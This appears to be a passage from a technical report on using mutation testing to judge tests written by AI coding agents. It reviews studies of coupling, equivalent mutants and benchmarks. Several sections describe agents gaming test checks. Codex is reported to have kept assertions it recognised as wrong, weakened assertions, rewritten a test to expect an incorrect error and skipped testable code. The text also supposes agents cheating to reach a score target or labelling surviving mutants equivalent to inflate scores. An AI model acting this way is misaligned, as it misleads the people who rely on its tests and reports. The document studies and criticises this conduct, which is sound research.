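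Andrews and colleagues also studied seven smaller programs with faults that engineers had planted by hand. The test suites caught a larger share of the mutants than of the hand-planted faults, by 22 percentage points on average, probably because the people who built that collection had discarded faults that too many tests caught. Andrews and colleagues conclude that mutants represent real faults better than hand-planted faults do.

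Even when the averages agree, a single suite's mutation score may not predict how many real faults it catches. On the Space program, the suites' mutation scores ranged from 65% to 82%, while the share of real faults each caught ranged from 53% to 97%. Namin and Kakarla later repeated the Space experiment with another mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutation score and the share of real faults caught.

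Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) include that replication in their review of earlier work in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, and report a far larger study of their own. They collected 357 real faults from the histories of five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. For each fault, they isolated the developers' fix from unrelated changes, which gave two versions of the program that differed only by the bug. They also built pairs of test suites that differed only by one test, which exposed the bug. They then made mutants of the fixed version and checked whether the extra test killed any that the other tests had missed. If it did, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants.

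By this measure, 73% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant. Some of this reflects coverage, since a test that runs new code will usually kill mutants there. But in 258 of the 480 pairs, the extra test ran no new statements, so line coverage would have missed the improvement. The mutation score still rose in 59% of these pairs.

The other 95 faults (27%) were coupled to no mutant. Just and colleagues read through them and sorted them by what a mutation tool would need:

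| What a mutation tool would need | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger version of an existing operator | 25 | two arguments in the wrong order |
| A new operator | 7 | a forgotten call that makes text safe for a web page |
| No obvious operator would work | 63 | an incorrect algorithm |

The last group contains 63 faults, 17% or 18% of the total. In 37 of them, the developers had to rewrite or modify the algorithm. Seven came from code that should not have been there, and five from calls to a similar but wrong method. A tool could in principle try every possible method at every call, but that would produce an unmanageable number of mutants.

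Adding a test that catches a real bug may raise the mutation score only slightly, even when the bug is coupled to mutants. When the extra test ran no new statements, it killed only two more mutants on average. The study had 230,000 mutants for 357 faults, or about 640 per fault, so two more kills would raise a typical score by about 0.3 percentage points. A small difference between two suites' scores therefore means very little.

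Just and colleagues also used three tools to generate 35,141 test suites automatically. For 194 faults, some suites caught the fault and others did not. A suite's mutation score correlated with whether it caught the fault, usually moderately or strongly, and in four of the five programs this correlation was significantly stronger than the one for statement coverage. When they compared suites only on mutants that both ran, the suites that caught the fault still had significantly higher mutation scores for 182 of the 194 faults.

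### Does a higher score just mean more tests?

The 2014 study by Just and colleagues controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests. A larger suite tends to kill more mutants and catch more real faults because it tries more inputs, so the two measures could rise together even if killing mutants had little to do with catching faults. Average suite size in the study ranged from 21 tests for one configuration to about 48,000 for another. Size wasn't the only factor, since the suites of 48,000 tests came from a tool that checks only for crashes, and fewer than 1% of them caught the real fault.

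Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, studied real faults in C and Java programs. When they held test suite size constant, all the correlations between mutation score and fault detection were weak. However, the suites with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. The researchers therefore still recommend mutants as a guide for improving a suite, but don't consider mutation score a good predictor of how many faults it will catch.

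In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Yiqun Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) object to holding size constant. They argue that size is neither a confounding variable nor something an experimenter should set directly. A tester who works through surviving mutants writes a new test for each gap, so raising the score makes the suite grow. Comparing only suites of equal size removes part of the benefit the experiment is meant to measure, and it requires suites that no tester would have written. They propose comparing whole testing methods in a way that accounts for size without holding it constant.

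These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Andrews and colleagues compared the average difficulty of detecting mutants and real faults. The 73% figure is the share of faults for which the test that exposes the fault also kills a mutant that the other tests miss. A correlation between mutation score and fault detection across suites of equal size is much harder to achieve, because most mutants in a program are unrelated to any particular fault. Of two suites with 50 tests each, one might kill 80% of the mutants and the other 78%, but only the second might contain the test that exposes the fault. This can happen even if 73% of faults are coupled to some mutant.

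This favours judging agents' tests by working through individual surviving mutants rather than by ranking suites by mutation score. A rise in score from 30% to 80% is probably a real improvement, but a rise from 78% to 80% could easily come with worse detection of the bugs that matter.

### Faults that are not small slips

The competent programmer hypothesis assumes that the author understood the task, but an agent can write tidy code for the wrong task. If "recent orders" meant orders from the last 30 days and the agent returned the last 30 orders, a one-character edit won't fix the program. Missing features are even harder to mimic with mutants, because mutation operators only alter existing code. If the agent forgot that customers can cancel orders, the tool has no cancellation code to mutate, and a suite can kill every mutant without testing a cancelled order.

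People make these mistakes too, as the 37 faulty algorithms show. But there is another reason to expect that the 73% figure is too optimistic for agents' own tests. Just and colleagues made their mutants from the fixed program, so an operator could delete a statement that the programmer had originally forgotten. Their automatically generated tests also came from the fixed program, so the expected values were right. An agent testing its own faulty code has only the program with the bug, so its mutation tool can't delete the missing statement and its tests can't take their expected values from a correct version.

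Researchers call this the clean program assumption. Chekam and colleagues challenged it in 2017, using faults in developer-written code. They still found that mutation testing led to higher fault detection, according to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026). Hamidi and colleagues then asked whether that result holds when language models write both the code and the tests.

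Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted Python tasks from four benchmarks. For each task, each model wrote ten programs from the original description and ten from a version with deliberate defects, such as an ambiguity or a missing detail. Of the 233,300 programs, 73,785 gave different results from the benchmark's reference solution. These faults include some caused by poor instructions rather than coding mistakes.

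Most of these faults were easy to expose. The researchers removed 43,272 that at least a quarter of their tests could reveal, reasoning that almost any testing would find them. They then kept only the hardest remaining fault for each task and model, which left 6,066.

For each faulty program, a model wrote a pool of tests. The researchers picked tests from the pool at random and kept each one that raised the measure under study, which was statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. They stopped when the selected tests matched the whole pool on that measure, and repeated the process 100 times per fault. They then counted triggered and detected faults separately. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and the reference give different results on its input, and detects the fault if its assertion also rejects the faulty result.

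The suites chosen for mutation score triggered 32.2% of the faults on average, against 32.9% for statement coverage and 38.9% for branch coverage. Mutation score generally did best on BigCodeBench, which supplied nearly two thirds of the faults, while branch coverage did best on a set of entry-level problems. The differences were small, and none of the three measures was much better than choosing the same number of tests at random.

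Detection was far worse, at about 1% to 2% for all three measures. The tests often ran the right input but accepted the wrong answer, which tends to happen when a model writes tests after seeing faulty code. Such tests fail condition 1 of the 1980 formalization, and raising the mutation score cannot fix that.

Hamidi and colleagues next tried to correct the oracles. They kept the inputs from tests that triggered a fault and asked a model to write new assertions from the task description, without seeing the code. Detection by the mutation-based suites rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. The finding that corrected suites caught at most about 30% of the faults comes from the best case, GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, where detection rose from 1% to 28.6%. Across all models and benchmarks, the corrected suites caught an average of under 9% of the faults, which is a better guide to what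 the correction achieved.

The new assertions made no difference to the suites chosen for statement or branch coverage, which is hard to interpret. Hamidi and colleagues explain that the inputs had stayed the same, but that explains only why coverage did not change. Better assertions on the same inputs should have helped those suites detect more faults too. The apparent advantage of mutation score in this experiment may therefore come from how the researchers rebuilt the suites.

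They also conclude that mutants do not couple with models' faults as they do with people's, because models make different kinds of mistakes. The experiment does not establish this, because it had no comparison group of human faults, and choosing the hardest fault for each task would have lowered the rates for human faults too. A model wrote all the tests from which the suites were drawn, so a fault that none of those tests triggered counted against every measure. The programs were short functions, and four of the five models were smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' systems.

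The near-zero detection rate is the more reliable finding, because the tests had the right inputs in about a third of cases and their assertions still missed nearly all the faults. A team that raises an agent's mutation score without checking the expected values in its tests would be addressing the smaller problem.

### Mutants that language models write

Having a language model write the mutants might help with faults that no simple operator imitates. A model can base its mutants on mistakes that seem plausible in a particular piece of code, whereas an operator applies the same edits everywhere.

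In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making mutants with language models against older, rule-based tools on 851 real Java bugs. Their main measure, the "real bug detection rate", measures whether the tests that expose a real bug also kill mutants made from the same program. It does not count bugs found with the help of mutants. The rate was 76% for methods based on language models and 44% for rule-based tools. The best method, which used the model DeepSeek-V3, reached 91%, compared with 67% for Major, the tool that Just and colleagues had used.

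The measure has a weakness, because almost any test kills a mutant that breaks the whole program. A stricter measure is the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the tests that fail on a mutant with those that fail on the real bug:

similarity = tests that fail on both ÷ √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the bug)

If a bug makes four tests fail, a mutant makes nine fail, and three tests fail in both cases, the similarity is 3 ÷ √(4 × 9), or 0.5. A mutant that makes every test fail gets a low value unless the bug also makes every test fail.

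In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to 1,991 real Java bugs. Their system, SMART, searches 130,000 past bug fixes for ones that resemble the code at hand and shows them to the model as examples. They also trained the models on 13,760 mutants coupled with real bugs, taken from projects outside the evaluation. SMART's detection rate was 93%, compared with 58% for the prompt from the 2025 study. Average similarity rose from 0.26 to only 0.38, so even SMART's mutants caused quite different test failures from the real bugs.

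In one example, SMART changed a call that counts a table's rows into one that counts its columns. This resembles a kind of bug that Just and colleagues thought no practical operator could imitate, in which a programmer calls a similar but wrong method. A language model doesn't have to try every method in the program, because it can pick one that a programmer might confuse with the correct method.

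Model-written mutants also waste more effort. In the 2025 study, 76.4% of GPT-4o's mutants compiled, compared with 97.6% of Major's. Duplicates made up 7.8% of GPT-4o's mutants, while Major produced none. GPT-4o had a slightly higher share of equivalent mutants, at 3.1% compared with 2.0%.

A different approach is to show the model the existing tests and ask it for a bug those tests miss. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, tried this with five models on two sets of short Python problems. On the first set, 88% of the mutants passed the basic tests but failed a much larger hidden suite, which confirmed that they were real faults. The figure was 12% when the models did not see the tests and 4% for a rule-based tool. On the second set, the figures were 79%, 23% and 6%.

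Having a model select bugs because the tests miss them is an efficient way to find gaps in a suite, but it is not evidence that the mutants resemble real mistakes. It also makes the mutation score hard to interpret, since it lowers the score even for a good suite. For measurement, kqr's practice of telling the model not to read the tests first is more sensible.

On current evidence, model-written mutants resemble real bugs more closely than rule-based mutants do, at least in Java code written by people. It is unknown whether they also resemble bugs in agents' code, because none of these three studies compared mutants with such bugs. A model might be good at imitating its own typical mistakes, but if it had misread a requirement, it would probably not plant a bug that depends on that misreading, because the buggy code would match its interpretation of the requirement.

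### Why a zero needs fewer assumptions

A high mutation score is evidence of a strong suite only if the planted bugs represent real ones. Mälardalen University's research project page *EXACT Experimental Analysis of the Coupling Effect Hypothesis in Software Testing* states that if the coupling effect does not hold for real software, mutation analysis cannot reliably show whether a program is thoroughly tested. When an agent tests its own code, the expected values in the tests also have to be right. Hamidi and colleagues found that they were usually wrong when the code had a hard fault.

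Interpreting a test's kill count of zero doesn't depend on either hypothesis. If a tool makes 30 changes to the code a test runs, each of which affects the code's behaviour, and the test passes every time, then it has missed 30 actual changes. This is true even if programmers and agents rarely make those particular mistakes. The zero may still have an innocent explanation, but the reason to read the test is just as strong if the coupling effect is false.

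## Mutants that no test can kill

A mutation tool edits a program's text without checking whether each edit changes what the program does. Some edits don't, and the resulting programs, called equivalent mutants, pass every valid test.

Suppose the shop uses this function to find its largest order, with totals in whole numbers:

```python
def largest(totals):
    best = totals[0]
    i = 0
    while i < len(totals):
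        if totals[i] > best:
            best = totals[i]
        i = i + 1
    return best
```

Here are five of its mutants:

| Change | Effect | Can a test kill it? |
|---|---|---|
| `i < len(totals)` to `i != len(totals)` | none, because `i` rises in steps of 1 and stops exactly at the length | no |
| `totals[i] > best` to `totals[i] >= best` | sometimes replaces `best` with an equal number | no |
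| `i = 0` to `i = 1` | skips comparing the first total with itself | no |
| `best = totals[0]` to `best = totals[1]` | crashes if the list has only one number | yes, but only with such a list |
| `i < len(totals)` to `i <= len(totals)` | reads past the end of the list and crashes | yes, with any list that isn't empty |

The first three are equivalent, and the third slightly improves on the original. The fourth looks harmless too, because the loop goes through the whole list anyway, but a list with one number exposes it. Researchers call a killable mutant that keeps surviving a suite "stubborn". Stubborn mutants are the most useful for improving a suite, and they are easy to mistake for equivalent ones.

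Equivalence also depends on what a test may observe. *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) counted a Java mutant as equivalent if no test could distinguish it from the original through the program's ordinary interfaces. This rules out measuring the running time, so the `i = 1` mutant is equivalent even though it does slightly less work. Of the 215 equivalent mutants they found, 2% were in code that could never run, 67% ran without changing the program's state, and 31% changed the state without affecting any observable result.

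### Why no tool can find them all

Researchers have known since the early 1980s that no tool can correctly decide, for every program and every mutant, whether the two are equivalent. The reason is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Take any program, call it `mystery`, and put it inside a function:

```python
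def wrapper():
    mystery()
    return 0
```

Suppose a mutant changes `return 0` to `return 1`. If `mystery` stops, the two versions return different numbers, so a test can kill the mutant. If `mystery` runs forever, neither version returns anything, so the mutant is equivalent. A perfect equivalence checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) proves by a similar route that no program can determine whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function. That result alone doesn't settle the question for mutants, which differ from the original by only one edit. The wrapper shows that the problem is no easier for mutants, even when the edit changes a single constant.

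Many mutants are still easy to judge, like the first one in the table. But every detector must sometimes miss an equivalent mutant, label a killable one as equivalent, or fail to reach an answer.

### Redundant mutants

Equivalent mutants lower a score, whereas redundant mutants usually inflate it. A mutant is redundant if every test that kills some other mutant also kills it. In the table, the `<=` mutant crashes on every non-empty list, so any test that kills the stubborn mutant also kills this one. The simplest redundant mutants are duplicates, which behave identically to each other but differently from the original.

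Suppose a tool makes 20 mutants of a function and 15 of them crash on every call. A test that calls the function and asserts nothing then scores 75%. Kushigian and colleagues cite a simulation by Kurtz and others in which test suites that were as little as 20% complete could score 80% or more.

### How common they are

In *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants* (2012), Schuler and Zeller classified 140 surviving mutants by hand, 20 from each of seven Java programs. They called a mutant killable only after writing a test that killed it, and classified the other 63 (45%) as equivalent. The share of equivalent mutants ranged from 25% to 70% across the programs. Because the existing tests had already killed most of the killable mutants, Schuler and Zeller estimated that about 7% of all mutants were equivalent. Classifying a mutant took almost 15 minutes on average, and the longest took more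 than two hours.

Papadakis, Jia and colleagues (2015), in *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, instead compiled the original and the mutant and compared the machine code. If the code is identical, the programs must behave identically. For example, a compiler may well produce the same instructions for `y + y` and `y * 2`, a pair from COINSE's lecture slides on mutation testing.

One study compiled 129,161 mutants from six large C programs, including the text editor Vim, and compared the resulting code. It found that 7.4% of the mutants were equivalent to the original and another 21% duplicated other mutants. These are minimum figures, because programs can behave identically without compiling to the same code. On 18 other C programs, for which people had already identified 990 equivalent mutants, this method found about 30% of them. If it did equally well on the six large programs, roughly a quarter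 of their mutants were equivalent.

Kushigian and colleagues estimated a much lower rate. They spent more than 160 hours judging 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects and found 215 of them (11%) equivalent. But the sample left out mutants that the projects' tests had already killed, which cannot be equivalent. After correcting for this, they estimated that 1.8% to 5.2% of each project's mutants were equivalent, with a median of 3%. They had aimed for a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points per project, which is wide for rates this low.

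### Why the rates differ

Some of the difference depends on whether equivalent mutants are counted as a share of all mutants or only of those that survive. If 5% of all mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80%, then 25% of the survivors are equivalent. That share rises as the tests improve, and reaches 100% when they kill every mutant that isn't equivalent.

The choice of mutation operators matters at least as much. One operator in the C study replaced a number with its absolute value, which has no effect on a number that is never negative. The compiler alone identified 24% of those mutants as equivalent. Another common operator inserts increments, turning `return a` into `return a++`. In Java this returns `a` and then adds 1 to a variable that the program never reads again.

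When Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues extended the compiler method to Java, it classified 5.7% of mutants as equivalent. Kushigian and colleagues calculate that the figure would have been about 0.3% without the increment operator. Major, the tool they used for their own study, lacks that operator. Small programs can have very high rates. *Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2012) reports about 40% for versions of a short program called tcas.

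A low rate of equivalent mutants isn't always a good sign. Changing `a < b` to `a >= b` reverses the condition, so nearly any test that runs it will kill the mutant. Changing it to `a != b` matters only when `a` is greater than `b`, so killing that mutant takes a better test. In a loop like the one in `largest`, no test can kill it. Kushigian and colleagues describe this as a basic trade-off in mutation tools. A tool can avoid equivalent mutants by making only obvious changes, but a high score is then weaker evidence that the tests are good.

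People also make mistakes when they judge whether a mutant is equivalent. Papadakis and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Acree in which testers judged 50 mutants and were right about 80% of the time. They mistook equivalent mutants for killable ones somewhat more often than the reverse.

Language models also write mutants that no test can kill. In *LLMorpheus*, Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2025) examined surviving JavaScript mutants written by a CodeLlama model and found that 20% were equivalent and 78% changed the program's behaviour.

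### What they do to a score

Suppose a tool makes 120 mutants of an agent's code, 12 of them equivalent, and the agent's tests kill 96:

raw score = 96 ÷ 120 = 80%

adjusted score = 96 ÷ (120 − 12) = 88.9%

The adjusted score is the better measure of the tests, but calculating it requires knowing which 12 mutants to leave out.

No valid suite can get a raw score above 90% on this code. If a team requires 85%, the agent's suite fails, even though it kills nearly 89% of the mutants that any test could kill. If the team requires 95%, even a perfect suite fails. An agent told to keep working until it reached 95% could succeed only by changing the code or by cheating, for example with a test that checks the text of the source file instead of the code's behaviour.

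Comparisons between projects are also unreliable. Suppose a second project has 120 mutants, only two of them equivalent, and its tests kill 98. Its raw score of 81.7% is higher than the first project's, but its adjusted score of 83.1% is lower. Comparing two suites on the same mutants avoids this problem, because the equivalent mutants lower both scores equally. Duplicates can still distort that comparison. As Papadakis and colleagues point out, one suite may score higher only because it killed a mutant with many copies.

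The correction is often smaller than in this example. At the 3% rate that Kushigian and colleagues estimated, about four of the 120 mutants would be equivalent, and the adjusted score would be 82.8%. A correction that small matters little unless the pass mark is very close to the score or to 100%.

Equivalent mutants are more of a nuisance for someone reviewing the survivors. Half of the 24 survivors in the original example are equivalent. If a reviewer takes 15 minutes on each of those, they will spend three hours on mutants that no test can kill. Some of that time may be useful, because an equivalent mutant can reveal unnecessary code, as the `i = 1` mutant does.

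### Detection with compilers and simple rules

A detector needs to examine only the surviving mutants, since a mutant killed by a valid test can't be equivalent. Comparing machine code is a safe first step because it doesn't discard killable mutants. In the C study, compiling and comparing took less than three seconds per mutant. But in Kushigian and colleagues' Java sample, two versions of the method found only 3% and 5% of the equivalent mutants. The better version took 2,938 hours of processor time on the full set of 1.2 million mutants.

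They wrote ten simple rules to replace it. One rule stops the tool from changing `<` to `!=` in the condition of a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of 1. The rules caught 29% of the equivalent mutants in the sample without discarding any killable ones, and took about 1.3 hours to run on the full set. The rules are not strictly safe. For instance, some assume that a collection's size is never negative, which may not hold for a badly written collection.

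Even so, the rules missed about 70% of the equivalent mutants. Many of these are equivalent because of code in other parts of the program, such as methods that ensure a variable is never empty.

### Detection with language models

Meta's ACH system uses language models to write mutants and then tests that kill them. It also uses a model to check whether each mutant is equivalent. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports this model's precision (the share of mutants it labeled equivalent that were equivalent) and recall (the share of equivalent mutants it found).

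The researchers judged 381 mutants by hand and found that 137 (36%) were equivalent. When "unsure" was counted as "equivalent", the model had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47. It missed more than half of the equivalent mutants, although the researchers found all but ten of the 381 easy to judge.

Two simple steps raised precision to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. The first was to discard mutants whose text was identical to the original, which made up a quarter of all mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. The second was to strip out comments added by the mutant-writing model. In 93 of the 381 mutants, that model had added only a comment, sometimes describing a bug it had not introduced, which could easily mislead the checking model.

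The higher figures are therefore mostly a result of easy cases. The first calculation left out the identical mutants, and adding them as correct detections was enough to raise recall from 0.47 to 0.69. Meta's researchers acknowledge that the results reflect the kind of mutants in the sample more than the model's skill at judging equivalence. They also used a looser standard than usual, counting a mutant as non-equivalent if it changed any local value, even if that change could never affect the result. By this standard the `i = 1` mutant of `largest` is not equivalent, although no test can kill it.

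In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on a public collection of 3,302 Java mutants and 1,088 C mutants. They used half for training and half for testing. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They averaged separate scores for equivalent and non-equivalent mutants so that the rarer kind counted equally.

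Small models with extra training on the task did best. UniXCoder, with 110 million parameters, reached 86.6% on Java, and CodeT5+ reached 91.6% on C. GPT-4, a larger model, did badly when simply asked without examples, scoring 53.6% on Java and 19.4% on C. About five in six of the C mutants were equivalent, so answering "equivalent" every time would have scored about 45%.

Current models can probably do better than these results when asked directly. The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, the prompt allowed only a "yes" or "no" answer, and no model tested reasons at length before answering. The results for the trained models may be too favourable, because the training and test halves contained different mutants of the same few dozen programs. The increment operator was also the most common in both test sets, so success there may not carry over to a tool like Major.

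### The cost of a wrong verdict

In the example with 120 mutants, 12 of the 24 survivors are equivalent and 12 are killable. Suppose a detector removes all 12 equivalent mutants but also six of the killable ones. The score rises to 96 ÷ 102, or 94.1%, and nobody looks at six real gaps in the tests. If the detector instead removes six equivalent mutants and no killable ones, the score is 96 ÷ 114, or 84.2%, and someone still has to deal with the six equivalent mutants that remain.

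Whether it is worse to miss an equivalent mutant or to discard a killable one depends on how the mutants are used. Meta's engineers review the tests that ACH writes, not the mutants, and each of those tests has already killed a mutant. A missed equivalent mutant therefore wastes only computation, whereas discarding a killable mutant could mean losing a useful test, so Meta values precision more than recall. Missed equivalent mutants are a much bigger problem for people who have to read the surviving mutants themselves.

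In grading, discarding killable mutants is a more dangerous mistake than keeping equivalent ones, because it makes weak tests look strong. An agent should not decide which of the mutants that survive its own tests are equivalent, since its score would rise with every mutant it called equivalent.

### Why the zero-kill flag is more robust

Equivalent mutants distort pass marks and would distort a training reward that used the raw score. They rarely cause trouble when the aim is only to find tests that kill nothing, because they leave a sound test with no kills only if every mutant it reaches is equivalent.

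If 10% of mutants are equivalent and a test reaches only one, there is a 10% chance that the test had nothing to kill. If it reaches ten, the chance would be one in ten billion if the mutants were independent. The actual chance is higher because equivalent mutants tend to occur together, for example in code that only makes a program faster, but it still falls quickly as the number of mutants grows. A tool that flags a test for killing nothing should therefore report how many mutants the test reached, counting duplicates once.

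### Keeping only mutants that a trusted suite kills

A benchmark with trusted reference tests, such as TestSuiteBench, can avoid the problem by keeping only the mutants that those tests kill. Each kill proves that the mutant is not equivalent, so a score of 100% is always possible. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) describes a similar filter, which removed every mutant that gave the same output as the original on the study's own test inputs, because finding the equivalent ones by hand was impractical.

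This filter also removes killable mutants that the trusted tests miss. Suppose the trusted tests kill 100 of the 120 mutants. The filter removes the other 20, of which 12 are equivalent and eight are stubborn. If one agent's tests kill 92 of the remaining 100 and four of the stubborn mutants, they score 92 out of 100. Another agent's tests that kill the same 92 but none of the stubborn mutants get the same score.

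Most new code has no trusted suite, so the filter cannot be used on it. Where there is one, the score can only reward an agent for killing mutants that the trusted suite also kills. If the trusted tests for `largest` never tried a list with one number, the filter would discard the `totals[1]` mutant as if it were equivalent, and an agent that tested that case would get no credit for it.

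## Benchmarks that measure agent-written tests

Several research groups have run test suites written by language models against planted bugs (mutants), and the best scores range from about 25% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from how each group chose its programs and mutants.

### More mutants killed, and more vacuous tests

Pasternak and colleagues made the most direct comparison between agents and people, using 80 open-source projects in each of Python, C++ and Rust. They deleted the projects' tests and had three agents write new ones: Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, Cursor running Grok 4.6, and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. To stop the models from recalling the original tests, they renamed identifiers, deleted much of the documentation and cut off network access. They ran the agents' suites and the original human-written suites against the same mutants.

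They also stubbed the code to find vacuous tests. If A is the set of tests that pass on the original code, and Sens is the set of those that then fail, hang or crash on the stubbed code:

vacuous-test rate = |A \ Sens| ÷ |A|

If 50 tests pass on the original code and 46 of them fail on the stubs, the rate is 4 ÷ 50, or 8%. The averages across projects were:

| Author of the tests | Mutation score | Vacuous-test rate | Line coverage | Tests per project |
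|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 81.8% | 13.5% | 92.6% | 299 |
| Cursor | 77.6% | 12.3% | 91.3% | 162 |
| Codex | 72.4% | 8.1% | 87.3% | 47 |
| People | 62.5% | 10.7% | 76.2% | 263 |

Of the three agents, those with higher mutation scores also had larger shares of vacuous tests. The number of tests probably explains much of this, since extra tests can raise a suite's score and vacuous ones don't lower it. At these average rates, a typical Claude Code suite would contain about 40 vacuous tests and a typical Codex suite about four.

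Three agents are too few to establish a general trend, and their order varies across the data. In C++, Cursor had a higher vacuous-test rate than Claude Code (14.8% against 14.5%). The human suites had the lowest mutation score, but their vacuous-test rate was between those of Codex and Cursor.

On average, the agents' tests were about as likely to be vacuous as people's. Pasternak and colleagues compared the two project by project and found that the agents' rate was half a percentage point lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 points lower to 2.6 points higher, which is no evidence of a difference. Since people leave vacuous tests in mature projects at a similar rate, such a test is weak evidence of anything peculiar to agents.

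Some of the tests counted as vacuous may be false alarms caused by C++ and Rust stubs that return a default value. The rate for human tests was 7.9% in Python and 13.2% in Rust, and the agents' rates were also higher in Rust, so the stubs or the languages may account for part of the difference. In Python, where such false alarms are probably rarest, the agents ranked in the same order as before, with rates of 10.1% for Claude Code, 7.4% for Cursor and 3.9% for Codex.

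Pasternak and colleagues also report "mutants killed per test", which averaged 8.4 for people, 1.6 for Codex, 0.5 for Cursor and 0.3 for Claude Code. This figure is a poor guide to the quality of individual tests because it divides the suite's total kills by its number of tests, rather than counting the mutants each test kills. With at most 120 mutants per project, a suite of 299 tests can't average more than 0.4, however good the tests are. The human average also depends heavily on C++, where it was 21.3, compared with 1.4 in Python.

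### Scores fall as projects grow

The agents did much better than people on small projects, but their lead shrank as the projects got larger:

| Author of the tests | Up to 1,000 lines | 1,000 to 5,000 lines | 5,000 to 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86.3% | 81.7% | 75.2% |
| Cursor | 85.2% | 78.6% | 64.7% |
| Codex | 83.7% | 73.1% | 54.6% |
| People | 67.4% | 61.6% | 56.6% |

Codex lost its entire lead on the large projects. It wrote an average of 32 tests for a small project and 58 for a large one, although the large projects had at least five times as much code. Its line coverage fell by 18 percentage points and its mutation score by 29, so its tests ran less of the code and checked less of what they ran.

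Codex's vacuous-test rate hardly changed, at 8.3% on small projects and 7.9% on large ones. A low mutation score on a large project may therefore have little to do with vacuous tests. Codex's suites became weaker mainly because they were missing necessary tests, which neither stubbing nor a per-test kill count can detect.

The human baseline may also be lower than it would be for other software. The projects were open source and had at most 10,000 lines, and Pasternak and colleagues acknowledge that commercial software often has more mature tests.

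The same agents were less reliable at translating existing tests. For 50 of the C++ projects, the researchers supplied a Rust version of the code and asked each agent to translate the human-written tests into Rust. The original suites had an average mutation score of 55.9%, and the translated ones averaged between 48.9% and 51.4%. Translation lowered the score in 55% of projects, and in the worst case all three agents lost nearly 70% of the original score.

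### Wrong answers that Codex kept

A mutation score can't expose an assertion that expects the result of an existing bug, so Pasternak and colleagues also read the agent's reasoning. They examined 675 transcripts of Codex writing tests, three for each of 225 projects. In 75 transcripts (11.1%), they found evidence that Codex had kept a faulty oracle in the final suite. Two examples described earlier, the circle with the wrong area and the river-data test rewritten to expect the wrong error, are among these 75.

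The faults included requiring behaviour the agent had recognised as wrong, accepting whatever the program did with malformed input, and weakening an assertion until it no longer checked the intended property. Tests with either of the first two faults can kill mutants, as the circle test does.

The 11.1% is a share of runs, and the share of individual tests with a faulty oracle must be much smaller, because each run produced dozens of tests. But the 11.1% probably understates how many runs were affected, because an agent that copies a wrong value without noticing may show no sign of the error in its reasoning. The transcripts also come from one model in one agent, so the rate could be quite different for Claude Code or Cursor.

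Other problems were more common. In 103 transcripts (15.3%), Codex left relevant source code unread or knowingly skipped behaviour it could have tested. In 376 (55.7%), it did not try to measure coverage. Codex ran its tests and repaired them until they passed, but this did not show which parts of the program the tests had missed.

The researchers then ran Codex on 41 projects with a prompt aimed at these faults. The prompt told Codex to list all the source files first, to work out expected values from a stated rule or an independent calculation, and to measure coverage once the suite passed. It also told Codex not to change an expected value just to match the program's output. The average mutation score rose from 70.0% to 73.6%, and line coverage from 92.2% to 96.4%. The vacuous-test rate fell only slightly, from 3.9% to 3.6%. None of these measures shows whether Codex kept fewer wrong expected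 values, which was the most important fault the prompt addressed. A suite that no longer accepted buggy output as correct could even score lower, as the shop example showed.

### Tests written from a specification

TestSuiteBench contains 165 command-line applications. For each one, Egashira and colleagues give agents a specification, typically about 5,600 words long, but no code to copy answers from.

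The mutants are also unusual because each is meant to break a single requirement. The researchers picked six reference tests for each section of the specification. For each test, a coding agent edited the reference implementation to break a particular requirement and make the test fail. The researchers kept the best three mutants per section and had an agent refine them to change as little other behavior as possible. They then dropped any mutant that its intended test did not kill, or that more than 20% of the other tests killed.

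After this process, 73% of the mutants made exactly one reference test fail, compared with 32% before the refinement. Ordinary mutants are often much easier to catch, since changing a comparison in a central function can make dozens of tests fail.

Tests that fail on the reference implementation don't count towards the score. Without this rule, an agent could get 100% with one line:

```python
def test_everything():
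    assert False
```

A test that fails on the correct program as well as on every mutant gives no evidence that it can detect the planted bugs. The same is true of a test that expects the wrong output because the agent misread the specification. The benchmark runs each suite on the correct program three times and removes tests whose results vary, because a test that fails at random would appear to kill some mutants.

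The table gives each model's mutation score and validity rate. The last column is the share of reference tests passed by a program that the same model wrote from the same specification.

| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Reference tests its own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
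| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

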